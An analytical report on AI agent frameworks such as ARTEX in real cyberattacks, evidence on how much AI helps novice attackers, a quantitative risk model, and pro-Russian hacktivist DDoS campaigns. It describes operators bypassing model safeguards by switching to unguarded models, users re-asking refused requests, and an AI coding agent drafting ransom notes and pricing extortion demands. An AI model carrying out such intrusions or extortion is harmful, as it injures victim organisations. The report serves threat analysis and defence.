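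Reports then linked ARTEX to attacks on South Korean banks. On 8 October its developer, whom Greig describes as a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, publicly denied responsibility for crimes others had committed with it. He also took the code down, but others had already copied it. In November the FBI said that modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO were still circulating. Mirai's source code had spread in much the same way ten years earlier, although its makers had built it for attacks from the start.

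The FBI's first alert came during a series of technical failures in the United States. Microsoft's office software had stopped working for many users the day before, and aviation authorities halted flights nationwide for hours on the day of the alert. Several large banks then had problems. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, reported that no evidence connected ARTEX with any of these outages, although the timing had led to speculation.

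Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, observes that the notice of 5 December widened the warning from ARTEX to agent frameworks in general. According to the FBI, campaigns using such tools had targeted government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world since at least October. The "super intelligence" in the notice's title is only the American government's new term for AI. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, traces the term to an executive order. She adds that the FBI did not name the agencies attacked or the people responsible, and announced no arrests. The notice therefore does not show how many of the attacks succeeded.

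### Intrusions with ARTEX

The November alert describes two campaigns in more detail. In South Korea, attackers seeking money stole personal information about some 67,000 people from financial institutions. The other campaign was a supply-chain attack involving ConnectWise, an American company whose software helps other firms manage their computers. It affected customers of the company's cloud backup service and led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 organisations further down the chain. Because these were only attempts, the figure shows how widely the attackers tried but gives little indication of the harm they did. According to Greig, Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to hackers backed by the Chinese state.

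The FBI also reported that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access, or administrator-level control, in under three hours. The Russian intruders at TV5Monde took 19 days to get that far, though they may have faced stronger defences. They then spent weeks learning how the station worked. A group that wants to break something in particular still needs such preparation, even if an agent gains control of the network in an afternoon.

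The alert also said ARTEX allows people with minimal technical expertise to run complex operations against many targets. Neither of its two main examples is good evidence for this, because state-backed hackers carried out one and the skill of the South Korean attackers in the other is unclear.

### Which models the attackers use

ARTEX has no model of its own, so each operator connects it to one. It works with Chinese models and with the best American ones, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. The FBI found that attackers most often chose DeepSeek's Flash models, which were reasonably capable, cost little, and had no safeguards that the investigators could observe.

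Check Point's ten databases show the same preference. Operators had set up American models on only three of the ten systems. The researchers saw safeguards interrupt the work only with Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and the operator then switched to a more permissive Chinese model, which is easy in a framework that accepts any model. The attacker lost some capability and perhaps a little time, but the campaign continued.

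These choices also mean that attackers do not need the most capable model for the victims they currently pursue. Most of the campaigns Check Point saw were opportunistic, so the agents could move on when a target proved difficult. A cheap model might be much less adequate for a group targeting a single well-defended organisation.

### Why the counts differ

Operators give ARTEX instructions through a console, a web page that many users have left visible to anyone on the internet. Researchers can count these exposed consoles, but their totals vary widely. The FBI's November alert cited more than 1,600. Greig credits that number to the internet-mapping company Censys, but Lake's *ARTEX* (2026), written for Censys, gives 1,465. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) gives 1,608, which fits the FBI's wording better. ThreatRoundup reports 8,427, citing The Hacker News.

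| Source | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Lake | 1,465 | Machines with a visible console, in early November |
| Check Point | 1,608 | Consoles that were live and open to the public at the time of the research |
| Check Point | 2,557 | Systems that had a console then or earlier |
| ThreatRoundup | 8,427 | Visible consoles recorded at any time from 1 June to 24 November |

The largest number, 8,427, is a total of the consoles observed over almost six months, while the smaller numbers are snapshots. A console that ran for a day in September could be included in the total but would be missing from a November snapshot. The later count also covers nearly three more weeks, at a time when ARTEX was spreading quickly. Of the 8,427 consoles, 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew the code, which suggests the withdrawal did little to slow its spread.

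None of these figures counts attackers. Security researchers and companies' own testers run ARTEX too, and the publicity in October and November must have made many of them curious. One attacker can also run several consoles. Other attackers are missing from the figures because they keep their consoles behind a firewall or on a private network.

### Other frameworks

On 30 November the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its Canadian counterpart warned about ARTEX and four competing frameworks: Cairn, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and HexStrike. CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026) notes that the agency published no details of the incidents, so the warning does not show which framework attackers used in which break-in. Attackers can use the frameworks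 to work faster, hit more victims and try more ways into each one, but CISA said that the frameworks had changed neither the techniques attackers use nor the flaws they exploit.

The frameworks differ more in how people use them than in what they do. Cisco Talos found that PentAGI diagrams the attack as it proceeds and HexStrike connects to coding assistants that programmers already use. An operator can run Hephaestus, which is not on CISA's list, entirely from the messaging app Telegram. Talos also found more than 700 PentAGI installations that anyone could reach over the internet, a count with the same limitations as the ARTEX counts.

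An attacker may not need a specialised framework. The hacker whom Unit 42 investigated connected a DeepSeek model to an agent framework called Hermes and directed it through Telegram. UT Austin RSOC describes him as an opportunist working outside any state programme. His agent looked for targets and began attacks on its own. This saved him time in searching, but the break-ins that Unit 42 could confirm came from exploitation he had done by hand.

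More recent cases suggest that simple frameworks can do more than search. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) describes an October report by the security company CrowdStrike on four groups of attackers. Two groups had sophisticated frameworks and two had simple ones, and the two with simple ones still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded that expanding such a campaign was limited mainly by the budget for tokens (the small pieces of text by which companies charge for the use of a model) and less by engineering skill.

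This seems to conflict with Booz Allen Hamilton's argument that the framework makes a large difference to what a model can do. Both may be right, since CrowdStrike was writing about how attackers scale up. If a campaign can choose among thousands of poorly protected organisations, a simple framework will find some it can enter, and with a larger budget it will find more. A group with only one target might spend less in total, but it could meet defences that a simple framework never gets past. Budget also limits attackers less than it seems to, because cheap models are good enough for many targets and some attackers run their agents on stolen API keys.

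Attackers appear to have adopted agents quickly. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that the more adventurous attackers were beginning to move from asking a chatbot for help to having agents do the work. At the end of October, the group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave advice on recovering from intrusions that used agent frameworks. The November 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a growing shift to teams of autonomous agents. Some of the apparent increase may come from better detection, because Google's investigators see only part of what attackers do and were looking harder for agents by then.

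### Noise

Agents leave many traces when they try many approaches. TrustedSec cites an intrusion, described in Google's October report, in which ARTEX generated hundreds of logged events while trying to run commands on one web server. Some operators also leave the default settings unchanged, so the word "artex" appears in the traffic they send. Operators can have the agents work more slowly and quietly, but they then lose some of the speed and breadth that made the framework attractive.

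The FBI warned that ARTEX may reach its objective before defenders can organise a response, even if it triggers alerts. Cisco Talos likewise thinks the frameworks can work too fast for people to identify an attack, assess it and react in time. A small organisation with nobody watching its alerts at night would be particularly vulnerable.

Frameworks like ARTEX generate noticeable traffic, so at present they are better suited to quick theft and disruption than to espionage, unless the victim is not monitoring its network closely. A burst of strange traffic on the first day could ruin an insurgent group's plan to read an army's messages for months, but it matters little to hacktivists who intend to publish stolen files the next morning.

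### Who is known to use them

Most of ARTEX's known users are criminals seeking money or hackers linked to China, according to Cisco Talos. The ten operators Check Point described mainly targeted cryptocurrency firms, gambling sites and payment services. Some of them ordered denial-of-service attacks on gambling websites, a common hacktivist method, but Check Point judged that the campaigns it saw were mostly about money. Amazon found several separate groups linked to China using the framework, and also described a campaign in which criminals used live deepfake video to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

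None of these investigators identifies a hacktivist, terrorist or insurgent group among the users of ARTEX or the other frameworks. This is weak evidence that no such group has tried them, because the FBI did not name the attackers in its December notice and many intruders remain unidentified. Hacktivists usually claim their attacks, so the lack of a known case is somewhat stronger evidence about them than about an insurgent group trying to stay hidden. But a group that claims an attack has no particular reason to mention the software it used.

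Agent frameworks will probably also make such groups harder to recognise. Investigators who see a fast, well-organised intrusion have usually had reason to suspect a skilled team, and often a government, but one person with a modest budget could use these frameworks to produce some of the same signs. Anthropic's *attack navigator* draws on 13,873 observations of malicious activity, all of which fitted into a standard catalogue of attack techniques. One attack used an unremarkable number of techniques but stood out because an agent had coordinated it, and the catalogue has no category for that kind of coordination.

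## How much AI helps people with little expertise

The FBI has said that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations. This is a claim about how much the tool helps novices, and tests of AI models working alone cannot confirm it. A model may break into a simulated network by itself but be of little use to a beginner who cannot install it or tell when it has gone wrong. A beginner who succeeds in an exercise may also fail against a company that monitors its alerts. Researchers therefore face three separate questions: what a model can do alone, what a novice can do with it, and what real attackers gain from it. They have the firmest evidence on the first, because they can run the same attack many times and count the successes.

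### What models can do alone

In the simplest tests, called capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a flaw or breaking a code. No model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview solved them 73 per cent of the time. AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that this length had doubled in 4.7 months. At that rate, if models could complete one-hour tasks in January, their successors would complete nearly six-hour tasks a year later.

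A single challenge tests one skill, but an intrusion takes dozens of steps, and a mistake in one can spoil the next. AISI therefore also tests models on simulated company networks. The 32-step intrusion that Mythos Preview was the first to complete takes place on one of these, The Last Ones, which is small and undefended. The attacker already has access to it, and AISI acknowledges that models are not penalised for setting off alerts. A second network, Cooling Tower, is used to simulate an attack on industrial controls. Zero Energy, the newest and hardest, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research and follows much of the standard advice on defence.

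The table's results for the two older networks come from AISI, and those for Zero Energy come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
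| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completes The Last Ones but never solved Zero Energy, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. After the two newer models solved it, AISI's chief executive wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

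In the test described in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the models had a connection to the network but no login. They were told to take control of the Windows computers in the research division and received no other guidance. The network's defences included a separate machine for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on each computer to detect attacks. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, while one by GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed and tested hypotheses about the hardened systems and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier networks, and an operator with little expertise could not have done it.

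Several features of the test made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines that face the internet. Nobody watched the alerts. AISI had switched off a Windows password protection that worked poorly on simulated machines, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. In other ways the test was harder than a real attack, because Zero Energy had no employees to deceive and none of the old, forgotten systems that agents are good at exploiting.

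Tests on real software and networks have given similar results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found an unknown flaw in a widely used database system and wrote an exploit that ran code on the server. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), researchers had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own framework, ARTEMIS, found nine genuine weaknesses and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional.

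Existing frameworks did worse than most of the professionals in the same study, so the design of ARTEMIS mattered. The agents also raised more false alarms than the people did, and a novice may spend days on a false alarm that an expert could dismiss quickly. AISI did not measure how much its models would help a human attacker. A person steering the agent might improve the results, as AISI noted, but a novice might also make them worse.

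### What novices can do with AI

The best evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The research institute RAND conducted the trial for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026, giving 157 people three simulated attacks to carry out from start to finish. The tasks involved moving through a network, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI.

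On the easiest attack, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them. But the study could also have missed a moderate effect, because dividing its 157 participants by skill and access to AI left small groups.

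AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people either enough basic skill or enough motivation to continue. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. This comparison is weaker evidence than the completion rates because it leaves out everyone who gave up, and AI may have changed who gave up. Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40 per cent of those had to ask again three or more times. Attackers who use models without safeguards would not lose that time.

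The participants used AI as a chatbot, so they had to understand each suggestion, carry it out and describe the result. After the trial, RAND's researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can run commands itself. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. These included attacks that technical participants had failed to complete in eight hours. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they intervened only when a process got stuck.

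Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code can now carry out such attacks, but they describe no new trial with novices. The people giving the instructions already knew the challenges and could recognise a solution. A real novice might give up at the installation, fail to notice that a process was stuck or believe a false report of success. The 18-point difference from the trial still probably understates what novices could do by 2026, because an agent takes over most of the work they failed at in 2025. The targets were undefended in both cases. In the second test, one agent also used progress that a different model had made on the same target. A group could do the same with a real break-in that the victim had only partly cleaned up.

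A much smaller study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026), followed one computer science student who had never done any penetration testing for almost a year while she learned to use an agent framework called CAI. After practising on other problems, she attempted five challenges from a national competition in Austria. The researchers compared her results with survey answers from 29 people who had tried the competition's challenges the year before.

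She solved four of the five challenges. On two of these she was faster than the average respondent who reported a time, and on the other two she was slower. One took her seven hours, compared with an average of less than two, partly because the framework could not operate a standard tool and she had to do a calculation by hand. She failed the fifth, a cryptography problem, after ten hours and 20 attempts. She usually tried more approaches than other people but spent less time on each.

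The student is also one of the paper's two authors and had about six years' experience running and engineering computer systems. Schachner and Wachter acknowledge that her background may explain how quickly she adapted to the tool. The study has only one participant and no comparison with how she would have done without AI, so it cannot measure uplift or separate the framework's effect from that of her experience, her practice or her interest in the result. The comparison group is also weak, because its members reported their times from memory, only four answered for each of the two hardest challenges, and about half said they used AI for some security tasks.

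A case study can still suggest how a tool helps. The student said she had not known where to start before the study, and that the framework gave her an overview of possible approaches and broke the problem into small steps. This fits RAND's finding that AI helped novices most at the beginning. She had also thought of hacking as something for an elite, which suggests that lack of confidence is part of the barrier. A hacktivist volunteer with an IT job might resemble her quite closely, but a fighter in an armed group who has no technical training would not.

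Results from a large hacking competition seem to contradict the idea that novices gain most from AI. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day event with 36 challenges, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times more tasks overall, and the gain reached 4.1 times among elite teams. Less skilled teams had weaker results. The organiser, Hack The Box, argues that the benefit depends on how well people can direct agents and check their output, but it sells cybersecurity training and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

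The teams also chose whether to use AI, so those that did may have differed in other ways. But the two sets of results can both be right. On an easy task, a novice gains a lot from knowing where to start, while an expert has little to gain. On a hard task, the novice may fail with or without AI, while the expert can use several agents and notice when one of them is wrong. A group without expertise would then gain most against weak targets. Better agents may turn some hard tasks into easy ones, as they did with RAND's challenges.

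Success with AI does not necessarily make people more skilled. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) examined six years of data from Carnegie Mellon University's student hacking competitions. They found a 43-point gap in rates of improvement between students who competed before AI tools became common and those who came later, and concluded that students can now get the right answer without learning how to find it. The gap may partly reflect other changes over those six years, such as in who entered. Schachner and Wachter's student said she had learned from using AI and could now do beginners' tasks unaided. But if Kearns and colleagues are right about most users, a group that relies on agents may carry out more attacks without acquiring the experienced people whom Smeets considers most important, and would then have nobody to turn to when the agents failed.

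### Attackers who appear to have little skill

Most of what researchers know about how real attackers use AI comes from companies that caught them, because attackers do not take part in controlled trials. Those companies have to infer how skilled the attackers were.

In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude Code searched for targets, collected passwords and helped decide which files to take. It then analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand and drafted the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic thought one person had done what would previously have taken a team.

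This case, often cited as an example of a novice with an AI agent, is better evidence of how AI saves labour than of how it makes up for a lack of skill. The extortionist had given the agent written guidance on preferred methods of attack, which a complete beginner could hardly have produced. Anthropic's report also describes a better example of a novice, a seller based in Britain who offered ransomware for between $400 and $1,200. Anthropic judged that this person could not have written or repaired the ransomware's essential parts without Claude. The company could read the conversations and see which problems the seller was unable to solve. Conversations are imperfect evidence of ability, because skilled programmers also ask AI to do things they could do themselves, but a long series of basic questions about the same problem is stronger evidence than a single request.

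In February 2026, Amazon's threat intelligence team described a larger campaign in which a Russian-speaking attacker, or perhaps a small group, broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries within about five weeks. The attacker used commercial AI services to plan the work and write tools. The victims had left the firewalls' management pages open to the internet, protected only by weak passwords, and Amazon saw no sign that the attacker had exploited flaws in the firewalls' software. In some networks the attacker went on to look for backup systems, as criminals often do before using ransomware.

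Amazon judged the attacker's own skill to be low to medium. Its investigators studied plans and source code that the attacker had left on a poorly secured server. The code had signs of AI authorship, such as comments that merely repeated the name of the function below them, and it failed in unusual situations. The attacker's notes recorded repeated failures against systems whose owners had installed updates or closed off access. The attacker usually then moved on to an easier victim.

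The signs of AI authorship are weak evidence of how skilled an attacker is, since expert programmers also let AI write their code. The failures are stronger evidence of low skill, because an expert would have got past at least some of those defences. But it can also be sensible to move on when there are hundreds of other victims to try. CrowdStrike found that simple frameworks were enough to enter many organisations, which suggests that such attackers often need little skill.

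Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious use and found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. It concluded that the old ways of distinguishing high-risk from low-risk attackers no longer worked as well. The analysis covered only accounts that Anthropic had caught and could study in detail, so they may not represent attackers in general.

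None of these cases measures how much AI helped, because nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without it. The British seller's case comes closest, if Anthropic was right that the product would not have worked at all without AI.

### What criminals write on their forums

Criminals' own discussions suggest that AI helps much less. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* summarises a study in which researchers from the universities of Edinburgh, Cambridge and Strathclyde searched a database of more than 100 million underground forum posts for discussion of AI since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. AI coding assistants mostly helped people who were already skilled, because using them well still took considerable knowledge. The safeguards on the main chatbots were also having a significant effect. Criminals had most success using AI to hide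 patterns that defenders look for and to run social media bots for harassment and fraud.

Cybercrime needed little expertise even before AI, which may explain much of the result. Most criminals already relied on automated tools made by others. A beginner who can rent a DDoS service or buy a working login gains little from a chatbot that explains how to build the service or steal the login. RAND compared novices with and without AI, but did not offer either group services sold on criminal markets. AI may therefore help real criminals less than it helps novices in a trial. It could help a political group more if its target is of no interest to criminals, since there may be no ready-made product for the group to buy.

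Forum posts are an imperfect record, because some members exaggerate and people with a profitable method have good reason not to share it. The researchers were due to present the study in June 2026, so they finished it before ARTEX appeared that summer. The study is good evidence that chatbots and coding assistants did not transform cybercrime in the three years after ChatGPT's release, but weak evidence about the effects of agents.

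The researchers also noticed that many forum members feared losing their ordinary IT jobs to AI. If AI displaced many IT workers, criminal groups might find it easier to recruit skilled people. This would lower the barrier to cyber operations even if AI didn't make novices more capable.

### A model of the added risk

AI can add to the harm from cyberattacks in several ways at once, by attracting more attackers, letting each of them attack more often, making the attacks more successful or making each success more damaging. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to estimate each of these effects and combine them. They multiply four factors:

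Expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success

The first two factors give the number of attacks. Murray and colleagues define volume uplift as the number with AI divided by the number without it:

Volume uplift = (attempts per attacker with AI × attackers with AI) ÷ (attempts per attacker without AI × attackers without AI)

Efficacy uplift is the chance that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the chance that it succeeds without AI. To estimate each chance, the researchers split an attack into steps, such as getting in, gaining further privileges and moving through the network. They assume every step is necessary, so they multiply the chances of completing each one, given that the attacker completed the step before.

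An example with invented numbers shows how the parts combine. Suppose that 50 groups each attempt four break-ins a year, and that AI attracts another 30 groups and lets each group make five attempts. With AI, each attempt is also more likely to succeed, but the average victim is slightly smaller, so each success does less harm.

| Invented figures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 50 | 80 |
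| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 5 |
| Total attempts | 200 | 400 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 15% |
| Successful attacks | 20 | 60 |
| Harm per success | $20,000 | $18,000 |
| Total annual harm | $400,000 | $1,080,000 |

The volume uplift is 400 ÷ 200, or 2, and the efficacy uplift is 15 ÷ 10, or 1.5. Harm per success falls to 0.9 times its former level. Total harm is therefore 2 × 1.5 × 0.9 = 2.7 times its former level, although no single factor more than doubled.

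Help with one step of an attack may not be enough for the attack to succeed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group has a 50 per cent chance of getting in, then a 40 per cent chance of widening its access and then a 50 per cent chance of achieving its aim. Multiplying these gives the 10 per cent in the table. If AI raises the chance of getting in to 75 per cent, the overall chance becomes 15 per cent. Even if AI made entry certain, the group would still fail four times out of five, because the later steps would be as hard as before.

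Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. With the best AI of October 2025, total risk rose in seven of the nine. It rose most for amateur phishing, because AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about the recipients. AI did not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. No single factor explained most of the increases, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important. Estimates were considerably higher for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks.

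In the model, AI increased the number of criminals who attack small companies with ransomware but barely changed the number who attack large ones. If that is right, AI adds more attackers against targets that were already feasible than against more ambitious ones.

Volume rose most for amateur phishing and for data theft with purchased passwords. It fell for state espionage, and total risk fell for both state espionage and ransomware against large companies. One explanation is that the AI tools of 2025 would have slowed down or misled teams that were already skilled. A second explanation, from Murray and colleagues, is statistical. The estimates without AI covered a wide, lopsided range of outcomes, while those with AI often covered a narrower, more even range. When only the first range includes a few very high values, the average falls even if the most likely value stays the same. The fall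 in espionage may therefore come partly from the estimation method.

All the estimates of uplift are based on judgement, because no data link benchmark scores to the number of real attacks. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small companies, then discussed their differences and revised their figures. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible numbers.

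The researchers compared human and AI estimates for the ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates differed by only 6 per cent on average, but the AI's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as the AI's. If experts would also have given higher estimates for the other eight scenarios, the published results for those scenarios are too low. But there were only nine experts and they disagreed widely, so their estimates are not a reliable standard either.

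The model also assumes that attackers can get around every safeguard and that defenders do not respond to AI with new defences. Both assumptions raise the estimates. The estimates are lowered by using the state of the art from 2025, before any AI model had completed one of AISI's simulated networks. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, which they offer so that other experts can say which ones they dispute.

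The method has two further limits when applied to political groups. It measures harm in dollars, which suits ransomware better than an attack meant to frighten people or steal an army's plans. It also compares attacks with AI to attacks without it, which Murray and colleagues note is difficult when a type of attacker has never tried a type of attack before. If ten armed groups that had never attempted a serious intrusion each began to try one a year, the volume uplift would be ten divided by zero, which is undefined. Yet at a hypothetical success rate of 10 per cent, they would carry out about one successful attack a year. A forecast for such groups would have to start with an estimate of how many would want to try, which no benchmark measures.

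## Denial-of-service attacks by hacktivists

Hacktivists mostly attack websites by flooding them with traffic, which takes much less skill than breaking in. These distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks are therefore a useful test of how much AI can help attackers who were not held back mainly by a lack of expertise.

### How a flood of traffic stops a website

A website's servers can answer only so many requests at a time, and its internet connection can carry only so much data. *Hacktivists* (2012), a paper on the technology and law of online protest, describes flooding as sending a server so much data that it handles new requests very slowly or not at all. Website owners use the same technique to test how many visitors a site can handle. In a distributed attack, the traffic comes from many machines, so the owner cannot stop it by blocking one address.

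Hacktivists can get the traffic for a denial-of-service attack from volunteers who run a shared program, from hijacked devices or from a service that sells attacks. Some of these services also use amplification, sending small requests to badly configured servers that then send much larger replies to the victim.

The size of a flood is roughly the number of machines times the speed at which each can send data. The figures in the table are invented but plausible.

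| Source of traffic | Machines | Speed of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' home computers | 400 | 20 megabits per second | 8 gigabits per second |
| Hijacked cameras and routers | 100,000 | 20 megabits per second | 2,000 gigabits per second |
| Hijacked cloud servers | 1,000 | 1 gigabit per second | 1,000 gigabits per second |

The 400 volunteers could overwhelm a website with a 1-gigabit connection if they all attacked it at once. If they split their traffic among 50 such websites, each would receive 0.16 gigabits per second, which its connection could carry. Many websites also pay a company to filter their traffic, and these companies have far more capacity than a few hundred volunteers could fill.

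Woollacott (2026) reports in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* that DDoS attacks have become fewer but more intense because attackers have built very large botnets and hijacked cloud servers. In one example, a cloud server sends as much traffic as 50 home devices.

Pogorelec (2026) explains in *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* that a service can fail while its connection still has spare bandwidth. A server does much more work to search a large database than to send a picture, so an attacker who requests many searches needs fewer machines, but does need to know something about the website.

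### How the attacks became easy

In the "virtual sit-ins" of the 1990s, protesters loaded the same web page again and again, at first by hand and later with simple programs. By about 2010 the hacktivist movement Anonymous was giving its supporters a program that ran the attack for them. Shakarian, Shakarian and Ruef (2015) explain in *Cyber Attacks and Public Embarrassment* that people could take part just by contributing their computer's power. Supporters no longer needed skill to attack, but they still needed it to stay anonymous, and many may not have known that the program left their internet addresses visible. In 2011 American authorities arrested 14 people over an attack on the payment company PayPal.

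Rented services then made attacks possible without volunteers. For *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015), researchers bought a month's subscription to each of 15 such services and used them to attack their own server. The subscriptions cost $2.50 to $18.99 each and less than $140 in total. The publication of Mirai's source code in 2016 also made botnets easier to build.

By the 2020s, a group could launch a DDoS attack with almost no expertise, but it still needed machines, or the money or supporters to get them.

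### NoName057(16) and its volunteers

The pro-Russian group NoName057(16) appeared in 2022, around the time of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. CSIS's *How a Cyber Alliance Took Down Russian Cybercrime* puts its following at about 4,000 volunteers. The group first attacked Ukrainian websites and then those of countries that support Ukraine. Its targets have included Swedish banks, more than 250 German companies and institutions, and Japanese shipbuilders.

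Volunteers install a program called DDoSia, which fetches a list of targets from the group's servers and sends traffic to those targets. They do not have to choose a target or understand how the attack works. The European police agency Europol, quoted in Computing's *Europol cripples pro-Russia cybercrime network*, said that volunteers often recruited friends or people they knew from gaming and hacking forums, and that DDoSia and its guidelines let new recruits start quickly. Rewards included badges, places on a leaderboard and payments in cryptocurrency, according to TechNadu's *NoName057(16) Dismantled*.

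Running the system is harder than joining it. Recorded Future's *Anatomy of DDoSia* (2025) describes two layers of control servers. The organisers frequently replace the first-layer servers and restrict access to the second layer, which makes the network harder to shut down. In the year to July 2025, the group attacked more than 3,700 websites and other hosts, and its daily target list averaged 50. At that rate, an average target would have been on the list for about five days.

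The group's working hours suggested that its organisers were in a Russian time zone, according to Recorded Future. This is weak evidence that the government directs them, since private citizens in Russia keep the same hours. In December 2025, however, American prosecutors described NoName057(16) as a project sanctioned by the Russian state and run partly by employees of an organisation that the government had set up. If they are right, some of the group's thousands of volunteers may not know of the state's role.

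### The police operation and its aftermath

Between 14 and 17 July 2025, police from many countries acted against the group in Operation Eastwood. They disrupted more than 100 computer systems and took much of its central server infrastructure offline, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pro-Russian Cybercrime Network Demolished in Operation Eastwood*. They also searched 24 houses, questioned 13 people and made arrests in France and Spain. Authorities issued seven arrest warrants, but some of the suspects live in Russia, where European police cannot arrest them.

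The authorities also used a messaging app to warn hundreds of suspected supporters that they could be prosecuted, in an attempt to discourage people from taking part. The warnings could deter someone who joined for a badge or a little cryptocurrency, though probably only in countries where the police might act on them.

CSIS expected the operation's success to be temporary, and the group did recover. In June 2026, *Russian hackers attack Europe for the Motherland* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that the group had started "Patriotic Online Games", which offered cryptocurrency for attacks on European targets. The organisers could replace seized servers, and the volunteers still had their own computers.

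The European Union imposed sanctions on the group on 16 November 2026. The Council of the EU's *Russia’s FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026) cites the group's attacks on government bodies, critical infrastructure and private companies. The sanctions freeze the assets of those listed and forbid people in the EU to give them money. According to Punto Informatico's *NoName057(16)*, the sanctions will obviously not stop the group, and the United States is offering up to $10 million for information identifying its members.

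A day later, Spanish police arrested a suspected member in Burgos, a 51-year-old former security guard. *Un membre du groupe de hackers prorusses NoName057(16) arrêté en Espagne* (Lazzaroni, 2026) reports that they found firearms, knives and more than 5,000 cartridges. The Spanish interior ministry believes it prevented the group from setting up its first physical cell, and investigators suspect the man of encouraging attacks on Ukrainians. No court has yet tested these accusations. If they are true, an online following that people could join without technical skill may also have supplied recruits for violence.

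### How often the attacks work

*ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), examined 4,875 incidents in Europe from July 2024 to June 2025 and attributed 79 per cent of them to hacktivists. Of the hacktivist incidents, 91.5 per cent were DDoS attacks, 5.1 per cent were claimed intrusions and 3.4 per cent were data breaches.

Only 2 per cent of hacktivist incidents interrupted a service, according to ENISA's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups*. That is about 77 interruptions in a year across the EU, where at least 88 groups claimed attacks. NoName057(16) made 63 per cent of the claims by the five most active groups but caused almost no confirmed outages. About 1.5 per cent of attacks by two of the others, Keymous+ and Mr Hamza, slowed or interrupted a website.

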